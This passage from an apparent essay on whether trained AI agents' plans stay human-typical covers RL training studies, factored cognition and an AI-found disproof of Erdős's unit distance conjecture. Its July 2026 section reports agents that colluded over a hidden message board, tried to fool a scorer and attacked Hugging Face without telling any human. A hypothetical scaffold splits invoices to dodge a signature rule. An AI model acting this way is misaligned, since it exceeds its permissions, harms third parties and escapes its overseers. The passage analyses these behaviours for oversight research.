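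*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar experiment. It selected tokens by the direction as well as the size of the disagreement, replacing those to which the trained model gave a much lower probability than the base model did. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model. Replacing randomly chosen tokens worked much less well.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, in over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B. More than half of the tokens had almost no entropy. Words that often turn an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", had high entropy, and the researchers call these tokens forks because they lead to different lines of reasoning. Training through only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training through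 all of them for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger ones. Training through the other 80% gave much worse results.

*Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also changed some choices the base model had been confident about, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain where training acts. One reason may be that the training signal is strongest for tokens the model considers unlikely. For a given score, the signal is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is 90 times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with 0.99. When researchers kept the least likely tokens out of the attempts used for training, the model improved much less, which suggests that training on results depends partly on steps the model would rarely take.

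### Can a few changed tokens mean a different plan?

In principle, training can change an agent's whole plan by changing one token. If a chain of thought reads "we could send reminders or", the next few words may determine what the agent does all week. The changes measured in *Sparse but Critical* were larger on average near the start of an answer, where a model usually commits to an approach.

But the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a plan has changed. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. If 38 choices each had a one-in-three probability, the base model would make all of them about once in 10¹⁸ answers. Yet the base model already solved 8% of the problems, and the swaps only tripled that. Most of the improbability must come from the exact wording, since the base model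 can reach a right answer through many other sequences of tokens. The same study found that training a model to imitate worked answers changed far more tokens than reinforcement learning did.

A more direct test is whether the base model would find the trained model's solutions if it had enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, as Karan and Du did. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

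This can happen if training concentrates on the problems where the model succeeds during training. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Given 256 attempts per problem, it will solve about 99% of them. A trained model that succeeds 80% of the time on nine problems in ten, and never on the tenth, is far more useful for a single attempt, but it will never solve more than 90% of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

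Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult school-level questions that it answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. Training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, could add new ones.

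Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect of this training depends on the task. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had found, trained models solved more problems in a single attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. They also cite earlier reports that prolonged training can broaden the range of problems a model solves.

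Even if a model solves more problems within 1,024 attempts after training, that doesn't prove that training created a new strategy. If the base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 10% chance of finding it within 1,024. If training raises the rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly find it, though the base model could already produce the same strategy. This makes little practical difference to a supervisor, because a plan that goes from one run in 10,000 to one in 100 will look new in the logs.

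Cheng and colleagues also examined the strategies themselves, which comes closest to comparing plans. They collected 16 responses from each model, base and trained, to each of 240 questions, and had a language model group the responses by main method, ignoring notation and arithmetic. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method found in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search.

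So training changed plans as well as wording. But 12.7% overstates how many methods were new to the model, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of base responses would also contain some methods missing from the first.

A method can also be new to the base model without being unusual for people. Binary search is a standard textbook method, so the trained model had moved towards what a competent programmer would do. These comparisons all use the base model as the standard, and its habits include those of beginners and careless writers, so none of them directly shows whether training makes plans more or less typical of people.

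Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests training on results could do either. In their simplified model, a very weak KL penalty leaves the trained model with the strategies that succeeded on the most relevant training problems, in the same proportions as before. Without any penalty, the model settles on whichever successful strategies were most common at the start. If polite phone calls and sliced invoices both bring in the money, and the base model proposes phone calls far more often, training should favour phone calls. If phone calls don't earn the reward and slicing does, training should favour slicing.

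Under the theory, strategies can also spread between tasks. A strategy that training rewards on one set of problems becomes more likely on problems the model represents in a similar way, even if it doesn't work there. For example, an agent that learned from programming exercises to look for the exact limit a test checks might also look for the exact amount above which a customer's invoice needs a second signature. This would be odd in an accounts clerk, though the habit is normal in a programmer. The proof makes strong assumptions about how models represent problems, and nobody has tested the theory on office work.

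### Do the steps still look human?

A trained model can write text that people find plausible and still choose differently from people. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated two skills that a single score would combine. In their task, one of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The player pressed buttons between two and 15 times and then had to identify the 90% button. In each round, up to three buttons were unavailable.

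The 46 people who completed all 100 games gave the right answer about 61% of the time, similar to the best models and not far below the 67.8% that perfect play achieves. People chose which buttons to press almost perfectly, losing only 1.5 percentage points through those choices, but they lost 5.8 points by drawing the wrong conclusion. Models with extended reasoning were worse than people at collecting evidence, losing 5.1 points through their choice of buttons, but better at weighing it, losing 2.9 points through their conclusions.

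This difference appears only over many games, because pressing the button that is second most likely to be the odd one looks sensible, and people do it too. Extended reasoning did make the models more like people in some respects. For example, they weighed early and late evidence more evenly and were less inclined to keep pressing the same button.

The difference was larger when models and people chose their own goals, which is closer to planning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe. Nobody told the players which potions to pursue, or that they would be tested on all six afterward.

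People usually worked out one recipe after another and then practised them in rotation. Most models preferred easy potions and tended to repeat the one they had just made. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had higher success rates than people during the game, but their rates dropped considerably in the test because they had learned fewer recipes. On a combined measure of behaviour, all five models were further from the nearest person than people were from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people on several measures. Asking models to reason first, or to act like the students in the original experiment, helped little.

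People chose the same potion again 54% of the time, so a reviewer who checked only whether each choice was normal would fail to notice a player who never tried a different one.

Neither study shows that training on results caused these differences. Guiomar and colleagues compared more reasoning with less, and Molinaro and colleagues compared finished models with people. Both used simple games, and the models tested in the potion game were mainly from 2025. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, performed near chance in the button game, and its choice of potions didn't match people's, so even training on human behaviour can fail to reproduce how people make a series of decisions.

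Training on results also doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. A page of private abbreviations that ends in the right number earns the same reward as a clear derivation. In the Countdown experiments, Qwen had already gone from writing comments a person might make to just listing combinations. Only a small share of tokens changed in *Sparse but Critical*, which suggests that those models still wrote mostly ordinary text, but longer training could have a larger effect.

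A KL penalty would discourage unreadable text, because the base model assigns it low probability. But the penalty for shorthand could shrink as the text goes on, as with the teacher's silence. The first few lines would incur much of the total penalty. After a page of shorthand, the base model would predict more of it, so further lines would add little.

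## Plans spread over many model calls and many agents

A model can reread a page of its own shorthand before it writes the next line, but many agents can't reread all their earlier work, because a week's work produces more text than a model can process at once. The scaffold therefore divides the job into separate calls and determines what text each call receives.

### How a scaffold cuts the history

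One call receives the overall task and writes a list of subtasks. The scaffold sends each subtask to a new call, often without the reason for it, because the reason takes up space and the subtask makes sense on its own. Another call shortens the result to a note, and later calls receive the note instead of the original work. Each call therefore starts with a request that looks like something a colleague might ask.

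Suppose a company gives the late-payment job to a scaffold of this kind. For one customer with an order worth 14,700, the calls might go like this:

| What the call sees | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Customers pay late, and the company wants to know what to look into | Find out how long each customer takes to approve an invoice |
| The customer's supplier guide, with a request for the approval times only | Three days up to 5,000, and 30 days above that |
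| Those times, with a request for a billing setting that gets invoices approved quickly | Largest invoice: 5,000 |
| The order for 14,700 and the billing setting | Three invoices for 4,900 each |
| The three invoices, with a request for a covering email | A polite email |

Most people given only one of these requests would respond in much the same way. A clerk who finds a size limit in the billing settings will assume that the software or the customer requires it. Only the second call includes the rule that large invoices need a second signature, and only the fourth divides an order. No single call contains the plan to avoid the signature by dividing orders, but the scaffold carries it out for 600 customers.

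The chain rule guarantees a human-typical plan only if each step matches what people would do given the full history. A model call given only a note can at best match what people do on average across all the situations that fit the note. Suppose 100 offices have the same note setting a size limit. The limit has an innocent explanation in 99 of them, and in one it serves to avoid a signature. Clerks who know the reason for their office's limit always follow it if it is innocent, but only 10% of the time if it serves to avoid a signature, so on average they follow it 99.1% of the time. A perfect imitator given only the note will also follow the limit 99.1% of the time, even in the office where informed clerks would follow it 10% of the time.

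Such a plan can arise without any person or model designing it. If the scaffold tries several size limits and keeps whichever one brings the money in soonest, it will settle on one just below the signature threshold, even if nothing about signatures ever appeared in any call's input.

Separate calls can also keep errors from spreading, as they did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, but there every call received the overall strategy.

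### A person who consults copies of himself

Factored cognition means splitting a large piece of thinking into many small ones, each done by someone who sees only a small part of the problem. Its purest form uses people instead of models. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) describes a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

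Write H(q, A) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult machine A. HCH is then a machine for which

A(q) = H(q, A) for every question q

In the discussion of the post, a reader pointed out that many machines may satisfy this definition, and some could be weird. For example, if Hugh always passes his question to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer satisfies the definition. Limiting the depth removes the ambiguity. At depth 0 Hugh works alone, and at depth n he can consult copies at depth n − 1, so the result depends only on how Hugh behaves.

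The argument that such a tree stays within human intentions resembles a proof by induction. If Hugh is a decent person who tries to help with whatever question he receives, the copies at the bottom answer in good faith. The copies above them combine those answers in good faith, and so on up to the top. No copy has a goal that Hugh lacks or earns a reward for results that he would dislike.

But a copy of Hugh who received the fourth request in the table would also divide the order in good faith. He could protect himself by refusing any question that comes without a reason. Every question would then have to include its reason, and each copy would need time to understand it. At the extreme, each copy might do one line of arithmetic in a calculation whose purpose none of them could work out. The tree's behaviour would then depend on the calculation and hardly at all on Hugh's character.

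The size of the tree is a further difficulty. If every copy of Hugh consults ten others and the tree extends six levels below the first, it contains 1,111,111 copies. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving an odd answer that persuades everyone above him, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which MIRI published with Christiano's comments. He granted that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as the person. However, exact imitation would require very large resources, and he understood Christiano to be settling for a less exact one. That makes it important to know how quickly trustworthiness falls as an imitation gets less exact, and Yudkowsky didn't think anyone knew.

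Yudkowsky also argued that it is much easier to train a system to do something than to do that and nothing else. For example, a test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but the program might also do something harmful that inspecting its solutions wouldn't reveal. Similarly, an imitation of Hugh could give all of Hugh's answers in training and still contain something that Hugh doesn't. More generally, he complained that Christiano's replies tended to address one difficulty in a way that made others worse, and that he couldn't see any version of the scheme in which everything worked at once.

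Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He was less convinced that they were as hard as Yudkowsky thought, and he expected other approaches to AI alignment to run into them too. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, with which Christiano had no major disagreements, lists how to state worst-case guarantees as a major open question. In the discussion of *Problems with amplification distillation*, a reader working with Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on factored cognition, conceded that building a system out of humans doesn't guarantee that it shares their aims. The reader thought it might help, but was quite uncertain how much.

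Most experiments have tested whether small pieces can add up to good work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise sections of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge the small summaries without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. A likely weakness is that a reasonable summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that seems trivial until the ending.

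Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found a benefit in cutting context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes how they had models divide a question into simpler ones and answer those in separate calls. The written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer much better than an ordinary chain of thought did, but the models lost some of the accuracy that a chain of thought provides. Leaving the main question out of a call prevents the model from bending its answer to fit a conclusion it already favours, but also from detecting that the conclusion is bad. Neither experiment measured whether people would have approved of the overall plan if they had seen it, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

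### Plans that no employee holds

Human organisations also carry out plans that none of their members hold. Suppose a company will divide an order into several invoices only if the goods went out in separate deliveries, the contract allows an invoice per delivery, and the customer has agreed. Three managers review an order, and each doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. They vote on each condition separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so the company divides the order. Any of the managers deciding alone would have refused. Philosophers call this kind of result the discursive dilemma.

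Most companies divide work rather than vote on such things, but the effect can be the same. An analyst could record the approval times, a systems administrator could enter the limit, and a clerk could issue the invoices. The scheme in the table could therefore arise in an ordinary office where every employee is honest.

This is less likely in an office because the clerk remembers earlier orders. By the time she has divided her fortieth, she will probably wonder why, and she may ask the analyst about it at lunch. A fresh model call has no memory of the earlier orders. A bad plan is also more likely to meet an objection when many people are involved. If 50 employees each handle some part of it and each has an independent 2% chance of noticing and objecting, someone will object 64% of the time.

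### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone formed a joint plan. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

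These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them, and could redact non-public information from what they wrote. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so AI agents did much of the reading. In the comments on the report's LessWrong post, one reader argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same month, and the two reports broadly agree on what happened.

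The trouble began with exercises that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, there were 198 exercises, out of 898, that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. One agent with an impossible exercise noticed that others were using the same internal software store and left a short request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

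The agents soon worked out the flags for their exercises, and as far as METR could tell, they could have submitted them and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check. The agents spent most of their joint effort trying to fool the imagined scorer or find out how it worked. When the vending-machine agent mistook an order for a delivery, it ruined only its own business, but this mistake spread to each new agent through the board.

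Agents also used notes in place of memory. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer decided not to inspect one piece of code because the founder already had. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of agents, many of which passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with the newcomer.

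The agents' organisation seems to have been looser than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The main coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and it played a minor part in directing the attack. Agents picked up conventions by copying each other. For example, one made itself a mailbox because the board had become too crowded, and others later did the same. METR warns that the AI agents that read the transcripts may have made the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

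The attack began when the founding agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful and asked whether anyone had login details. A day later, another agent found some on the public internet and posted them. The next morning, the same agent discovered a way to get files from the company's servers. A second agent confirmed it, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that time took part.

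METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 participants gave for joining during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely, but the labels suggest that a shared aim and shared news united the agents more than orders did. Joining also became easier to justify as more agents joined. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue.

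Most contributions took a form that would look ordinary in an office. Of the messages that METR could classify, about 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked for something and 3,800 coordinated work. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, another agent looked up how long a third agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected.

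Many contributions were plainly out of bounds, and the agents often wrote that they knew this. METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its exercise. In the invoice example, by contrast, the scaffold had removed the information that would have made a clerk hesitate. During the Hugging Face attack, someone who read one agent's reasoning would usually have had reason to stop it, though they wouldn't have seen how large the attack was. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, worried that in future incidents no single transcript would make the coordination obvious.

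Agents did object to particular steps. One asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied. Another LessWrong reader noticed that the agent that vetoed the email was the one that had found the login details and made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

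OpenAI traces the habit of leaving messages to training. It teaches its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents also wrote notes into shared systems, either as memory or to test the systems, and others found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, and over one training run the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became sharply more common. The July agents' cooperation therefore came partly from training, though no one had planned it.

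### One person or an institution?

Whether the attack was an atypical plan depends on the comparison. People who sit an exam in separate rooms sometimes pass notes, but they practically never recruit 700 candidates to break into another company for hints about the marking. OpenAI compares the agents' methods with those of established human attackers, and by that standard much of what the agents did is familiar. That comparison is more useful for defending a network, but the exam is better for judging whether the plan was human-typical because it matches the agents' situation.

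It is less clear whether to compare the invoice agent to a person or an institution. One clerk would never read 600 supplier guides, but a large company with a credit department might pay for the research. An institution is the fairer standard for how much work a system of agents can do. It is also fairer for judging what the system will get away with, provided the comparison includes the employees who would slow or stop the plan.

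The most obvious difference between agents and employees is speed. OpenAI found that its agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until more than a week later.

METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model. Human employees are less likely than copies of one model to overlook the same thing, because they bring different training and worries to a shared project.

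The agents put their own interests aside more readily than employees, who would usually ask what they would get in return. METR noticed no attempts to profit from others' work without contributing. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own exercises, and one with a very large budget agreed to sacrifice its run after others pressed it.

The biggest difference is that no agent told a human. In all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered it and none that tried. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of no report would have been below 0.1%. This is partly because the agents had no obvious way to report anything. One noted that there was no user to notify, and some treated the message board as the authority. But none of them looked for a way to report, and because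 most were copies of one model, nearly all of them likely shared any reluctance to do so.

The scaffold can supply some of the restraint that colleagues and company rules provide. OpenAI ran the July tests without the instructions and safeguards of its public products. In a later test with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions, its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it concerns actions that are recognisably out of bounds. An instruction not to break into other companies' systems would not address a clerk's request to keep every invoice under 5,000.

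## A mathematical case: the disproof of the unit distance conjecture

A proof is correct if every step is valid, so mathematicians can check it without knowing how anyone thought of it. In May 2026, a model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Experts could follow every step, and most of the tools were decades old, but nobody had combined them this way in the 80 years since.

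*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose reasoning model, with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies, that the company tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by signed comments from each of the nine mathematicians. Here a step is a move in a mathematical argument, such as looking for a counterexample, and the plan is the overall route of the proof.

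### The problem and Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. For five points, the maximum is seven. Mathematicians can't determine the exact maximum for large n, so they study how fast it grows. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

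A finer grid can give each point more neighbours exactly one unit away, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. With a spacing of one fifth, each point has 12 such neighbours. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

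Erdős made the grid finer as it grew, choosing numbers with more and more such sums. The number of pairs then grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some positive constant c. This count eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of n, but because c/log log n shrinks towards zero, it falls behind n^1.001 or any other fixed power above 1.

He conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is on the order of n^(4/3), well above the conjectured one. To disprove the conjecture, someone had to find a fixed ε above zero and arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

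### Enlarging the number system

The points of a grid can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of length 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5, moves a point by one unit. A good arrangement therefore needs many such shifts, most of which must lead from one point of the arrangement to another.

Erdős's shifts come from prime numbers. With the imaginary number i, some primes can be split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). We can choose either factor of each such prime, so each additional prime doubles the number of shifts. But these primes get larger: 5, 13, 17, 29, 37. Using 37 as well as the first four doubles the number of shifts and requires 37 times as many points to cover the same area.

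The new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some roots of polynomial equations, and everything arithmetic produces from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to write one of its members, so the numbers a + bi with fractional a and b form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime breaks into f pairs of factors. This gives f choices instead of one, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the degree.

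The number of points grows exponentially too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each increase of f by one multiplies the points by 1,000 and the shifts by 2. After ten increases there are 10³⁰ times as many points and 1,024 times as many shifts. The number of unit distances per point grows about as fast as n^0.1, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. The exponent holds steady because each doubling of the shifts multiplies the points by the same factor, whereas in Erdős's grid that factor grows with each doubling and the exponent shrinks.

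Two losses could cancel this gain. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number in the field, and the field's numbers may be spread so thinly that few fit into a bounded region. The gain can still exceed both losses, because Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that there are infinite sequences of fields, each containing the one before, in which both losses grow by at most a fixed factor per degree.

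The points also have to end up in the plane. A number in a field of degree 2f has f positions in the plane, depending on which roots its symbols stand for, and together these positions form a grid in a space of many dimensions. In the kind of field the model chose, a number with length 1 in one position has length 1 in all of them, so a shift can't move a point far outside the region in some other position. Keeping only one position flattens the grid onto the plane, and every shift is still one unit long.

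The improvement is tiny for any number of points a person could draw. The short version of the proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, has raised it to 1.014, but even with that exponent, multiplying n by 10¹⁰⁰ multiplies the guaranteed number of unit distances per point by only about 25. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement of a similar kind in which 1,345 points have 5,916 unit distances, while an ordinary grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. Experiments with small cases would therefore not have shown that the idea was promising.

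### Old parts, new use

Much of this was already in the literature. Other mathematicians had used the infinite sequences of fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed sequences in which infinitely many primes break up completely, which is more than the proof needs. The argument used to find the unit shifts resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used for a different purpose. Others had counted numbers of length 1 within a single fixed field.

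Alon and colleagues describe the growing degree as a new ingredient, and they identify the two lemmas that turn such fields into unit distances as the key novelty. The model's own version was somewhat more complicated than necessary. It used many primes where, as Sawin noticed, one is enough. It also used a type of field sequence that is slightly harder to write down, and the only published clue to why is that the model's reasoning mentions "nuisances" in the simpler type.

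### Four ordinary choices

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the construction. In Bloom's account, a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions together:

1. spend significant time on the unit distance problem;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worth a lot of time to extend the grid to other number fields;
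4. know class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the infinite sequences, well enough to see that existing results would finish the job.

None of these conditions is strange. Suppose one in ten suitable mathematicians meets each condition, independently of the others. Then one in 10,000 meets all four, and there is only about a 10% chance that anyone in a group of 1,000 suitable mathematicians does.

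Real choices aren't independent, and here making one may make another less likely. Someone who knows class field theory is well placed to meet the third and fourth conditions but is unlikely to work on discrete geometry. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, two number theorists among the nine, hadn't come across the problem until the model had solved it. If the people who know the theory never encounter the problem, the chance of the full combination is zero, even if each choice is common on its own.

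The model had better odds. OpenAI met the first condition by giving it the problem, and its training had evidently covered the theory. That leaves two choices, each with a one-in-ten chance on the invented figures, so one attempt in 100 would succeed. A company can make 100 attempts by running 100 copies of a model, while a person might need several careers to make that many serious attempts.

### How many hints would an expert need?

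Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, approaches the same matter through an idea he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers's version is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. Experts could also do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so he suggests a measure like

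2ᵏ + t

where t is the time they need once they have the right hint.

Suppose trying a hint takes one day. Experts would need 1,000 days to find a proof without help, 20 days after the right 5-bit hint and one day after the right 10-bit hint. There are 32 possible 5-bit hints and 1,024 possible 10-bit hints, so trying them all and then finding the proof would take 52 days or 1,025 days. With no hint, the total is 1,001 days, counting one day for the empty hint. The proof's complexity is the smallest total, 52. Very short hints leave the experts too much work, and very long hints don't help because finding the right one is as hard as finding the proof.

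For the unit distance problem, Gowers proposes hints along these lines:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, but keep the primes small.

Mathematicians make the first two moves all the time. In an imaginary book of hints, where the most useful hints have the shortest codes, "look for a counterexample" might take a single bit, with "look for a proof" as the alternative. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. If experts gave the conjecture a one-in-32 chance of being false, the advice to look for a counterexample would be worth five bits, because 2⁵ = 32. He had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove it.

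The third hint is more specialised. Gowers doesn't know the number theory well, so he consulted Sawin, who supplied the hint. Sawin expected it to help a lot, but probably not enough to make the rest an exercise. Gowers thinks the hint is fairly generic in context, since it amounts to replacing one fixed object with a sequence of changing ones.

He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than one that would have led experts to Guth and Katz's proof about a related problem. He admits this is wild speculation. If he is right, only a few choices make the plan improbable and the rest is skilled but expected work, as with the clerk who makes one rare decision and then follows it faithfully. A later experiment reported by Understanding AI gives this some support. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available,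 could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint.

### Why experts turned back

The obvious way to follow the second hint is to pick one larger number field and take more and more of its points. Sawin works out that this gives exactly the growth rate Erdős found, whichever field one picks. The fields differ only in smaller terms, which rise and fall without giving any field an advantage. Someone who tried one field and then another would conclude that the choice doesn't matter and have no reason to try an endless sequence of them. The gain appears only when the degree keeps rising while the region stays the same size.

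As in the earlier example of a plan with ten decisions, a searcher who can check only the finished plan has to try far more steps than one who can check each decision. A searcher extending the grid has no useful check along the way, because the natural intermediate test shows no progress.

Jacob Tsimerman had come close when he briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He writes that he thought of increasing the degree, but that this is "a very scary dynamic" which takes a lot of time and often fails. It requires choosing the size of the primes, the size of the region, and how many primes should split completely, and a condition that helps one part of the construction makes suitable fields harder to find. Tsimerman had sensible reasons to give up. A reviewer would have found it normal for him to consider increasing the degree, and probably just as normal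 for him to drop the idea.

### Was the plan unusual or only neglected?

The evidence that people don't follow this plan is stronger than the evidence for any office task in the earlier sections. Noga Alon, a leading figure in the field, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem, as have many in other areas. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the offer to $500. If 1,000 people had tried independently and none had found the construction, we could be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 would find it. Both the plan and the persistence it took are atypical by any reasonable standard.

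However, several of the nine think people could easily have found the construction. Bloom calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid, and Shankar considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. The short version takes a few pages and, according to Victor Wang, assumes one or two semesters of graduate number theory. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's.

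People also picked up the method quickly. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques against another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*, Bloom attributes this to people trying a bit harder once they know that something might be possible.

Wood's claim is plausible but can't be tested, because the experts now know the answer. It also assumes a group with the right expertise, time set aside for the problem and an instruction to look for a counterexample. Such a group would already have most of Bloom's conditions and Gowers's first hint. Wood says there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble it. Tsimerman, who had the background and did look for a counterexample, warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

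The two views are more compatible than they seem. People who choose their own problems almost never carry out this plan, but a well-chosen team told to try it might do so quite often. The late-payment example raised the same difficulty, since no clerk would read 600 supplier guides but a credit department might. In both cases, a competent person can recognise the steps.

### What patience and breadth explain

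Breadth of knowledge accounts for Bloom's fourth condition, and a later case suggests how far that breadth can reach. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred AI-written papers on open problems, and the mathematician Roman Sauer looked through them. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick of his own appears in two solutions to problems he considers as far apart as they could be. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had already been surprised by how often it worked for him.

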